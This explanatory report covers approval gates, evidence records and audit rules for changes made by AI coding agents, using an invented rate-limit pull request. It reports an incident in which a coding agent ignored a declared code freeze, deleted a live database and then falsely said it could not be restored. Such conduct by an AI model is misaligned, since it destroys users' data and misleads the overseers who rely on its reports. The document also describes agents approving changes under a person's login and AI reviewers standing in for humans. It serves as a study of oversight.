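# Approval boundaries and evidence records for AI-written code

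## Approval boundaries and evidence records explained

An approval boundary is a point in a workflow that an action may not pass until someone with authority has approved it. An evidence record is a structured entry that shows who made such a decision, why and when they made it, exactly what it covered, and the evidence that supported it. Software teams used approvals long before artificial intelligence, but they rely on them more now because coding agents write a growing share of code. These agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose code changes with some independence. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. If the figure, which is Google's own, is roughly right, much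 of the human work of programming there now consists of approving code.

### The vocabulary of a code change

A session is one run of a coding agent, from the first instruction to the end. Its transcript is the saved log of the instructions, the replies, and the tool calls with their results. A tool call is a request to do something such as read a file or run a command.

The other terms come from version control, the practice of tracking every change to a body of code. Most of the studies below use the code-hosting platform GitHub, whose glossary defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Git, the underlying program, gives each commit a unique ID. A branch is a parallel version of the code, where work can go on without disturbing the main version. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it joins a shared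 branch. New commits can arrive during the review, and the head revision is the latest version of the pull request, identified by its commit. The merge adds the change to the shared branch, and deployment then puts the software into use.

A required check is an automated test run that must pass before a merge. Branch protection is the group of platform settings that block a merge unless the change meets the rules on approvals and checks. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, these rules do not apply to administrators by default, so an organisation that wants them to apply to everyone has to choose that setting.

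### One change, three boundaries

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, illustrate their record design with an invented change. A shop's ordering service accepts orders at a web address, POST /api/orders. Ticket FIN-3678 is for adding a rate limit there, a cap on how many requests the service will accept in a given time. The ticket specifies a "token bucket", a stock of tokens that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and the service refuses requests while the stock is empty. A developer, Ada, gives the task to a coding agent at 08:51:02. The agent reads the company's development guidelines, looks up the service's routes and starts writing a new file, rate_limit.py, at 08:51:18. Commit bf02510 follows about twenty minutes and three sessions after the start, and goes to review as pull request 412. The sample log contains no approval prompts, so the stops that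 follow are additions to the example.

The earliest an approval boundary can come is before a single action. The agent proposes to write rate_limit.py or run the tests, then waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked this way by default at the time, asking before every file write and shell command. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows with agents that requires approval for fewer actions. Reading needs no approval, nor do edits inside the user's own workflow and data directories, but the system always asks before submitting a workflow, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

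According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now approves safe actions and blocks risky ones in the user's place by default on most plans. This can still count as an approval boundary if the authority lies with whoever accepted the check's rules in advance, but no person has looked at the particular action.

An approval boundary can also come before a whole stage of work. Ada's agent might first write a plan to add a token bucket beside the code that handles orders, limit each customer to 100 orders a minute, and include tests. It must not edit anything until she accepts the plan. Anthropic's Claude Code has such a mode, in which the agent can read and analyse before it edits. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the published documentation of four coding tools and found that two describe a stop for plan approval,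 though it applies only after a person has chosen that mode. If the agent has misunderstood Ada, and she meant 100 orders a minute for the whole shop, she can correct one line of the plan before any code changes.

But the code may depart from the plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an analysis of logs from seven projects with human approval gates, makes the general point that what an agent executed can differ from what a person approved. The code therefore still needs review after the plan is accepted.

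That review usually comes before integration, when pull request 412 is waiting to join the main branch. Branch protection might require a passing test run and one approval from someone other than the author. Deployment can have its own boundary, with named reviewers. This matters for the rate limit because the code starts refusing orders only once it is live. Some teams combine the two steps. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where anything that reaches the production branch deploys automatically, so approving a merge into that branch amounts to approving a release.

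Teams still need the earlier stops even if they review the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, advises teams to treat code review and action approval as separate checks. Suppose the agent had tried out its limiter by sending test orders to the live shop. A reviewer would not see those orders in the diff, which compares the old and new code.

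*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, bases the approval an action needs on its consequences and how easily it can be undone. Reading code is automatic, as is editing a private working copy if the diff can be inspected. A draft pull request goes ahead with a notice to the people concerned, a deployment needs a person's approval of that exact deployment, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. By this scheme, Claude Code's earlier default required approval too often, since most file edits are local and easy to reverse. The scheme depends on classifying each action correctly beforehand, which is harder for a shell command than for a file edit.

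None of this works if the boundary exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. The slides describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, an online coding platform. The user had repeatedly declared a code freeze, but the agent had credentials for the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies.

### What an approval fixes

"Add a rate limit" is a goal, and a great many different changes would meet it, among them one that allows each customer a single order an hour. The UT Austin slides therefore insist that an approval should cover one exact effect on one exact state of the system. The agent first prepares a precise statement of what it intends to do, and the person approves that statement. Five things need fixing, here with some invented details for pull request 412:

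| The approval fixes | For the rate limit | It lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Commit bf02510, with its limit of 100 orders a minute per customer | Anyone adds a commit to the pull request |
| Target | The main branch of the ordering service | Someone wants to use it for another branch, or for deployment |
| Decider | Ada's colleague, who has authority over the service | The colleague did not make the decision, or no longer has the authority |
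| Time | One merge, before the end of the day | The deadline passes, or the merge has taken place |
| Preconditions | Tests pass on bf02510, and the order-handling code is as the colleague saw it | A test fails, or another team's merge alters that code |

In the slides' worked example a program enforces this with a digest, a short fingerprint that it computes from the full text of the intended action. Change one character and the digest changes too. The program stores the digest of the approved statement with the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time fifteen minutes later and a random number that is good for one use. Just before execution it lets the action through only if

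- the current time is earlier than the expiry time,
- digest(current statement) = digest(approved statement),
- nobody has yet used the random number, and
- every precondition still holds.

If a test fails, the program stops and prepares a new statement for approval. Failure to reach an approver does not count as consent. The tests run this late because circumstances can change between approval and action. Ada's colleague may approve at ten, another team may rename the ordering route at eleven, and a merge at noon would then protect an address that no longer receives orders.

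Fifteen minutes suits a teaching example better than a code review, which may have to wait for a colleague in another time zone. GitHub's version of the idea is looser. GitHub records the state of the diff at the moment of approval, and a team can have it dismiss the approval if a new commit or the merge of a related pull request into the target branch changes that diff. A team may instead require that somebody other than the last person to push changes approve the latest push, in which case older approvals stay in force. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams worried about unapproved content being added to an approved pull request.

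Preconditions are most likely to be missed when they appear only in the text of a review. Manji reports that an engineer approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix to a misleading figure. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

### Four roles behind one account name

A GitHub approval consists of an account, a revision, a state such as "approved", and a time. Someone who looks up pull request 412 a few months later might see that Ada's account opened it, her colleague's account approved it, and Ada's account merged it. The account names don't show who wrote the change, who decided to accept it, who submitted the approval, or who executed the merge. In this case, an AI session wrote the code under Ada's login. Her colleague may have read the diff, made the decision, and told an agent to submit the approval, or may have left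 the whole judgement to the agent. A script may have executed the merge.

Manji measured this at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup with three engineers. From 3 October 2026 until the study ended on 16 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those of an automatic dependency updater, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one that an agent session had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji, who is the technical lead, admits to making some of those decisions personally, leaving others to the sessions, and keeping no record of which were which. As a result, nobody can now tell whether Manji or an agent decided to approve any given one of the 71 changes. The evidence comes from one small company and from the person who ran the process, but the arrangement required only that agents work through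 a person's login.

Event logs can also credit automation with a decision that a person made. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, examined 54 pull requests for which the platform's event log credited the merge to automation. In 33 of them (61%), a human had completed the review before the bot merged, so the bot only carried out a decision already made. A reader who has only the account names therefore cannot tell whether a person or a machine made the decision.

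This also complicates a principle that GitHub itself defends. Its *Code review in the age of AI* holds that the developer who hits "Merge" is accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it. That rule is clear enough about who is responsible, but it identifies who made the decision only when that person also does the merge.

### Logs, reasons and evidence

A log records what happened, a reason explains why somebody allowed it, and evidence supports the reason. In the rate-limit example, the log shows that the agent started writing rate_limit.py at 08:51:18 and reported at 08:52:01 that it had added the limiter. The colleague's reason for approving might be that a burst of automated orders had brought the service down the week before, and that a limit of 100 a minute would prevent a repeat without affecting ordinary customers. The evidence would be the incident report, the traffic figures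 and the test run on bf02510. A team can easily have one without the others. A complete transcript may not show why anyone thought the change was acceptable, and a reason given confidently is still a guess if no traffic figures support it.

A recorded reason is the decider's stated ground for approving or refusing a change, kept with the decision. Transcripts contain something similar, the agent's written working. In the sample log, the agent notes at 08:51:06 that it will check the guidelines and then put the limiter beside the order handler. This note explains the agent's next step, but not why a person with authority over the ordering service let the change in.

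An agent's account of its own work isn't good evidence either. After the Replit deletion, the agent reported that nobody could restore the database, but the restore worked. UT Austin concludes that a system should keep a receipt for every effect and check it against the actual state of the world.

An attestation is a signed statement that a named step or fact applies to a named object, for example that a certain test run passed on commit bf02510. Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature shows only that an expected signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false or omit an important fact.

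The same caution applies to approvals. Farrag and Saber write that an approval records that somebody with authority performed an act, not what that person understood. A change passes the gate whether the reviewer reads every line or clicks without reading. Farrag and Saber point out that this was true long before coding agents existed. A recorded reason helps somewhat, because others can challenge a false or empty one, but people can write reasons for changes they have not read.

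### When the author is a session that has ended

Separation of duties is the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one to approve it, so that a second person has a chance to catch a mistake or fraud. When a coding agent writes the change, it is no longer obvious who made it. Kainan and Hershman's sample record lists Ada as both the owner of the change and its reviewer. Her review is independent if the agent counts as the author, but not if she does because she set the task. GitHub takes the stricter view for its own agent. Farrag and Saber report that a user who asks it for a pull request cannot approve that pull request. The stricter view seems better because a person who has misunderstood the ticket will tend to misjudge the result in the same way.

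The rule also assumes that the maker will be available afterwards. A reviewer who finds the limit of 100 odd can ask a human author about it, and an auditor can ask the same question a year later. Once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask. Ada is still available, but she can explain only what she requested and what she read. Running the agent again would not settle the question, because the agent can handle the same request differently the next time, as Kainan and Hershman note. JFrog has an interest in the problem because it proposes a record format to solve it. The paper does not report the system in operation, but the observation does not depend on the product.

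That leaves the transcript, which may not be kept. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and when Manji reconstructed twelve weeks of work, he had them for only roughly the last five. Ada's sessions ran in April, so an auditor who wants to know in the autumn why the limit is 100 and not 50 depends on someone having written down the reason at the time.

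## Why a decision needs a recorded reason, and what audit standards ask

An auditor who asks why the limit is 100 orders a minute is holding someone to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly, in order to assess whether European officials answer to anyone. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body with the right to ask. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For pull request 412, the actor is the colleague who approved it, and the forum could be an auditor, a manager, or a customer whose orders the shop refused.

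The forum does not have to be the actor's employer or impose the penalty itself. Bovens points to audit offices, which can expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to act. A software company's outside auditor is in much the same position, since the customers who read the audit report decide what to do about it. But Bovens thinks some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

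He also separates accountability from transparency. Open records help a forum, but nobody has to examine them or answer for them. A company that saved every transcript and let all its staff read them would be transparent, but it would become accountable only when a particular person had to justify the decisions those sessions led to.

### From a name to a reason

If a forum is going to judge a decision on what the decider knew, the decider has to write it down at the time. An official or Ada's colleague can explain a decision in person, but Bashi AI, the London startup, merged about 19 changes a day over two weeks in October, and nobody will remember a year later what they thought about one of them. An explanation that someone reconstructs after a failure will also tend to fit the failure.

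A bare approval amounts to the word "approved". Compare a reason that the colleague might have written in April, again with invented details:

> I approve this limit because it would have stopped last week's burst of automated orders, which took the service down. The main risk is refusing a real customer. I relied on the test run on bf02510 and on the March traffic figures, where no customer went above 60 orders a minute. We have no figures for the Christmas season. I accept that for now, and we should look again in November.

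Suppose that in December the shop turns away a wholesale buyer who places 140 orders in a minute. The limit was clearly too low, but an approval with no recorded reason doesn't show what went wrong in April. The colleague may never have thought about large customers, or the March figures may have been faulty. Or the figures may have been right and the colleague may have seen the gap, but nobody looked again in November. Each case calls for a different fix, and in the last one the approval itself may have been reasonable.

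The written reason lets a reviewer check the March figures to see whether any customer passed 60 orders a minute, and confirm that the test run on bf02510 took place. It also protects the colleague, because people who know how a decision turned out easily persuade themselves that anyone could have foreseen the outcome.

Bovens adds that accountability works through the expectation of scrutiny as well as the scrutiny itself. A reviewer who expects a question about large customers may look at the traffic before approving. This is plausible, but his article is conceptual and does not test the claim on anyone, including people who approve code.

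The case for recording a reason is weaker for small changes. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, "fixes a spelling mistake" adds nothing to the diff. A reason is worth recording when the decider weighed one risk against another or accepted an unknown. Reasons for refusals are worth recording too. If the colleague turns down a limit of 50 and writes down that it would block wholesale buyers, the agent might avoid proposing it again in the next session.

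### Reasons that nobody meant

If people must write a reason for every approval, many will paste in "reviewed, looks good". Coding agents make it even easier to avoid writing a real reason. An agent that wrote a rate limiter, for example, can also write a persuasive case for accepting it, including a risk and a doubt, so the reviewer only has to click to approve. This may be worse than a pasted phrase, because a later reader could mistake the agent's argument for the reviewer's own judgement.

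Software will not catch many problems with a recorded reason. Kainan and Hershman describe policy engines, programs that compare a structured record with declared rules. Such an engine can check whether a record lists a human review, or whether the model was on an approved list. It cannot check in the same way whether a code change matched a requirement written in prose. By the same logic, a program can confirm little more than that the reason field contains text and mentions the right commit.

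It helps to ask approvers for reasons that could turn out to be false, such as "No customer went above 60 orders a minute in March." Anyone with the traffic figures can check that statement, so an approver who never looked risks being proved wrong. "Looks good" gives them nothing specific to check. An approver can still copy a true sentence from the agent's summary, so the reason is weak evidence of what they understood, but it is better evidence of what they were willing to be held to.

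An agent can collect the traffic figures and link the test run, but the person who decides to accept the gap over Christmas should be someone who can answer for it in December. If an agent drafted the reason, the record should name both the agent that drafted it and the person who adopted it. Otherwise it is unclear whose reason it is, just as it is unclear who gave an approval made through someone else's login.

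Even so, the objection is mostly right about a compulsory reason box on every change. At 19 merges a day, people will not write a thoughtful reason for each one. An organisation would do better to require reasons where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and to read a sample of them, than to collect thousands that nobody reads.

### Blame without control

Another worry is that the system works too well, and the approver's name makes them convenient to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can hold a person responsible for what an automated system did, even though that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

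Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing that there was too much water in the system, they shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps, which made the accident much worse. Plant management had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the chain of events. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the room, ran the plant and regulated the industry.

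The same thing could happen with code. A company could give a reviewer forty agent-written changes a day, complain when the queue grows, and blame the reviewer when one of the changes loses customer data. A written reason could make matters worse for the reviewer if the company treats it as an admission of fault. The evidence format that Kainan and Hershman propose leaves some room for this because it requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the list of reviewers optional. A valid record can therefore name the person who answers for a change without showing that anybody examined it.

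Elish's counterexample partly answers this. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its operators mostly escaped the blame. Patients' reports of pain were their only sign that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. A record made at the time of the decision could help then, provided that it shows what information the approver had. If the traffic figures were unavailable in April, the record should show that.

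Reviewers will seldom write "I had four minutes and thirty others waiting" where their manager can read it, so the organisation would have to record some of those conditions automatically, such as the queue length and which test results the reviewer could see. Besides information, a reviewer needs the time to read a change and the standing to refuse it. In Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, the pilots had the information to react, but the design of the automated system had in many ways left them poorly placed to use it.

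Her cases come from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and driverless cars, and they concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, so they can't show how often this happens to code reviewers. They are still evidence against keeping only the approver's reason. The people who decided that one approval was enough for the ordering service and who gave the agent its access had more control over the outcome than the reviewer who saw change number thirty-one. They should have to record their reasons too.

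### If people stop reading the code

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents have made human code review redundant for most changes. If that is right, a reason recorded by someone who approved code they could not usefully check is a formality, even if they wrote it honestly.

This position paper presents no new data. Monperrus takes four goals of code review from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what is changing. He argues that agents can serve each goal faster and more cheaply than people. A reviewing agent can read the whole file, its history and the test suite, and then fix the problem it finds. People, by contrast, spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review at large organisations and often take more than a day to respond.

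Monperrus thinks that the usual compromise, in which an agent writes code and a person reviews it, is a dead end. Agent-written code can be long, plausible and subtly wrong, and a person reading a diff has trouble noticing the errors. People approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and reviews become more superficial. He would have an independent agent review the code and bring in a human only when that agent is unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

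His evidence is uneven. He cites *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, for the claim that reviews of agent code turn into rubber stamps, but the paper predates coding agents by years. His case for the agents' ability relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, where the best agents were fixing more than 70% by late 2025. Fixing a reported bug until the tests pass is a different skill from deciding whether to accept someone else's change.

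Newer data gives some support to the point about attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development on GitHub. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use had a formal review by a human other than the author, and this rate hardly changed. The rate for pull requests with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, although the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also declined, but the paper treats this as only suggestive of less attention, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code. Open-source projects may also differ from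 companies whose clients audit them.

Even if Monperrus is right about defects, his four goals leave out authorisation. Pull request 412 could pass every test and contain no bug, and still refuse orders the shop wanted. Whether a limit of 100 a minute is acceptable depends on how many customers the business is willing to turn away to keep the service running. A reviewing agent can confirm that the token bucket works, but it has no authority to make that choice for the shop.

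Monperrus responds to the accountability objection by arguing that ethical scrutiny belongs in the requirements and in monitoring after deployment, not in the review of each change. This has some merit. The number 100 and the reason for it could go into ticket FIN-3678, and the agents could then check the code against the ticket, so the reason would still be recorded, but earlier. He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. He therefore agrees with the defenders of human approval that some changes need a person's approval, but disagrees about how many.

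Monperrus's scheme also requires someone to set the risk threshold, and that decision deserves a better reason than any single merge. If they classify changes to the ordering service as routine, that one judgement replaces hundreds of later approvals. A forum would want to know why they chose that threshold and what evidence they had about the reviewing agent's mistakes. The reason would also have to address a difficulty he concedes, that a model may miss the kinds of flaw that models of the same family tend to write. For security flaws, he proposes leaving the sign-off to advanced models that specialise in cybersecurity.

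### SOC 2 and criterion CC8.1

Audit rules require less recording of reasons than one might expect. Many software companies encounter these rules through SOC 2, an examination in which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The auditor uses the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). According to Manji's summary, criterion CC8.1 calls for an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but does not prescribe review by two people. Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence for the criterion, then found that it could not tell from its records who had decided.

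Each AICPA criterion has "points of focus" that describe what a suitable control tends to include. The one on approval, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, describes a process for approving system changes before implementing them. It doesn't mention a reason or a second person. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, nobody should be able to approve or test their own work under a 2022 revision of the points, which went further on separation of duties.

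That has less force than a two-person rule, although it sounds like one. The 2022 revision did not modify the criteria themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*), and a company does not have to address every point of focus. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

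The audit firm Sensiba, in *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, lists four ways to involve at least two people in a code change. A company can enforce peer review of the code, enforce approval of each release, keep developers from releasing to production, or set up alerts about changes and deployments. Only peer review guarantees that a second person looks at the code. Still, auditors have traditionally relied on reviews, approvals and separation of duties to show that a release is what management wanted, according to ISACA's *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management*. A company that replaced human approval with agent sign-off could argue that it meets CC8.1, but it would have to convince an auditor who is used to human approval.

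The SOC 2 criteria may change soon. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) reported that the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus still applied in August 2026 and that AICPA had published no replacement. In a training notice, KPMG said it expects updated, restructured criteria that AICPA has designed specifically for SOC 2 and the related SOC 3 reports.

### Rules that go further

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle card data. Its requirement 6.5.1, in version 4.0.1 (2024), comes closest to requiring a reason. Procedures for changing production systems must include the reason for the change and a description of it, its security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, and testing. However, the reason for a change is different from the reason for approving it. Ada's team wanted a rate limit because automated orders overloaded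 the service, and the ticket giving that reason would probably satisfy that part of the rule. But it doesn't explain why a colleague thought this particular limit was safe. A record of the security impact comes closer to explaining that, but it wouldn't need to cover the risk of losing orders from wholesale customers, which is not a security matter.

PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1 applies when an organisation reviews its own custom code by hand. Someone other than the author must do the review, and management must approve the code before release. Requirement 6.5.1 does not require a second person.

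Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies use. In Revision 5 (2020), control CM-3 requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with explicit consideration of their effects on security and privacy, document the decisions, and keep records for a period that the organisation sets. It does not require the documented decision to include the reasoning about those effects, so an agency could record its whole analysis or only the word "approved".

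SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. At the highest level of its source requirements, in version 1.2 (2025), two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised, so agents do not count. If Ada's agent opened pull request 412 under its own account, two people would have to agree to it. If the agent used Ada's login, Ada would appear to be one of the two, whether or not she had read the code. GitHub's own approval rule can be easier to meet because, as Manji reports, GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number.

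| Rule | Does it demand a reason? | Does it demand an identified approver? | Does it demand a second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | No | It demands approval, but leaves the approver to the organisation | No, though a point of focus recommends separation of duties |
| PCI DSS, 6.5.1 | Yes, for the change itself | Yes, documented approval by authorised parties | No, but 6.2.3.1 does for manual code review |
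| NIST SP 800-53, CM-3 | Not expressly, but the approver must consider security and privacy | It demands a documented decision, and leaves the approver to the organisation | No |
| SLSA source requirements, highest level | No | Yes, authorised humans | Yes |

None of the four expressly requires whoever accepts a change to record their own reason for doing so, which is what a later reviewer most needs to judge the decision. An organisation that wants this reason recorded will have to add the requirement to its own rules.

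### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging and human oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, but writing code is not among the uses it lists as high-risk. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems are mainly those for listed uses, such as recruitment and judging a person's creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

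A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would therefore have to make sure that the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it. If a coding agent wrote part of that software, Article 12 would not require the company to keep the agent's transcripts, but the Act's separate rules on technical documentation could still require it to describe how it developed the system.

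## What coding tools put up for approval and what they log

None of these rules requires a company to keep an approver's reason for accepting a change, so what records it keeps depends largely on its tools and their settings. The tools' documentation, which vendors revise often, describes the controls each tool offers but not how well they work or how many teams turn them on.

### What runs freely, what waits and what the tool refuses

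Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does most of its work inside a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, Codex can act within those limits without asking for approval. It has to ask before it edits a file outside the permitted folders, reaches a blocked network address, opens a new website in its browser or runs a command that needs wider permissions. If Ada had used Codex for the rate limit and allowed edits to her working folder, it could have written rate_limit.py and run the tests without asking her. It would have had to ask before downloading a library from a blocked site.

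*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic Engineering Blog, 20 October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's use. The figure comes from the company itself, and it doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

The sandbox separates actions that need approval from those that don't by where they take effect, which is only a rough guide to how much they matter. An agent could badly rewrite the shop's order handler inside the working folder without triggering an approval request, while a harmless download might trigger one. The bad edit should show up later in the diff, so the division is sensible as long as somebody reviews the merge.

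When Claude Code asks for approval, the user can give a one-off or a standing approval. Anthropic's documentation shows the prompt for the command npm test, which runs a project's tests. The user can approve it once, approve it along with every later command that matches npm test *, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which an automated check makes most of these decisions. A standing approval for a command is saved in a settings file and applies to all future sessions in that repository, but one for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

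A standing approval specifies much less than the approval of pull request 412 described earlier. It covers a pattern of commands and doesn't expire, and a rule such as `npm test *` doesn't show why Ada thought those commands were safe. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep such rules narrow, for example by allowing one test command instead of everything that begins with "python". Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can also manage the rules centrally, by keeping permission settings in version control and distributing them to all their developers. The version history then shows auditors who changed a rule and when, and whoever changed it can explain why in the commit message.

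Farrag and Saber found that auto mode by default blocks Claude Code from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or deploying to production. A model determines which actions are blocked, but a person can manually approve a retry. Auto mode is off by default for enterprise plans and unattended sessions.

When a session runs unattended, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a person's approval, according to *Hooks as approval gates*, a lesson in one of Anthropic's courses. The lesson's example therefore treats an approved merge as the approval and lets an automated process release code from the main branch to staging, a test copy of the live system, without a prompt. The lesson adds that the gate works only if the agent cannot write to the records the gate reads, such as change tickets.

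GitLab, a code-hosting platform with its own agents, has a beta feature called *Agent tool governance* that divides tools into those that read information, those that create or modify something, and those that delete. An administrator can let each tool run freely, require the user's approval, or make the tool unavailable, which hides it from the agent. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser. If GitLab keeps failing to look up the rules, the agent gets no tools.

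When a tool needs approval, the user sees its name, a description of what it will do, and buttons to approve or reject it. GitLab's page doesn't mention a field for stating a reason. According to a table on the page, the agent asks before every write and delete by default, but according to a later line, any tool without a rule runs without approval. Administrators would do better to set each mode explicitly than to rely on either default. The three categories are also coarse, since adding a comment and changing a deployment setting both count as writes, but administrators can correct for this by adjusting individual tools.

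In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems had approval of individual actions in April 2026, and 16 had configurable limits on what the agent can reach.

### A reviewing agent in place of the user

Codex users can have a second agent answer the approval requests that would otherwise wait for them. The sandbox and its limits stay the same. The reviewing agent sees the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

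The reviewer works from a written policy that a company can adapt. OpenAI designed it to block actions such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations, searching for login details, weakening security in a lasting way, and causing irreversible destruction. The reviewer gives a reason for each decision. If it refuses, Codex passes the reason to the main agent and tells it to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex interrupts the work.

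Suppose Ada's agent asks to send the March traffic figures to an outside charting service, and the reviewer refuses because the file contains customer data. Ada can approve the request herself, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the request again, along with her approval, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

The rationale is closer to a recorded reason than a click on "yes" is, because the decider states it at the time. But the decider is a model, whose authority comes from whoever switched the option on and accepted the policy. The steps OpenAI describes for overruling the model don't include asking Ada for a reason, so the transcript could omit why a person went ahead even if it fully records why the model refused.

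Codex's reviewer can approve a request without a person seeing it. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. The claim holds only if "alone" means without a sandbox or a policy that people have set. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and that it examines only requests to cross the boundary.

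### Who may approve a merge

GitHub's notice *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) explains that every review by Copilot, the company's AI assistant, now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards the merge rules, but an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that does. If a repository requires one approval, Copilot's could be the only one.

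The feature is off by default. An administrator can control it for the whole enterprise, one organisation or one repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. The shop might let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to the ordering service. New commits dismiss Copilot's approval, so it is tied more firmly to a revision than a human approval is, unless the repository has turned on the same rule for people.

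When Copilot's cloud agent writes the change, it cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and a human must review and merge it, according to the documentation that Farrag and Saber archived in August 2026. The person who requested the change cannot approve it either. GitHub says this rule keeps the expected controls intact. GitHub also doesn't run automated workflows on the pull request until someone with write access clicks to approve them, although a team can turn this requirement off.

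In late August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer could automatically review pull requests by bots, including the cloud agent. The September notice doesn't address whether Copilot's approval can count for those pull requests. A company that uses both features should find out, because a change that one part of Copilot wrote and another approved might have had no human reviewer. The August update also lets people submit a reason when they resolve one of Copilot's review comments. This is a small step towards recording why people accept a change, but the reason only covers what they did about a comment.

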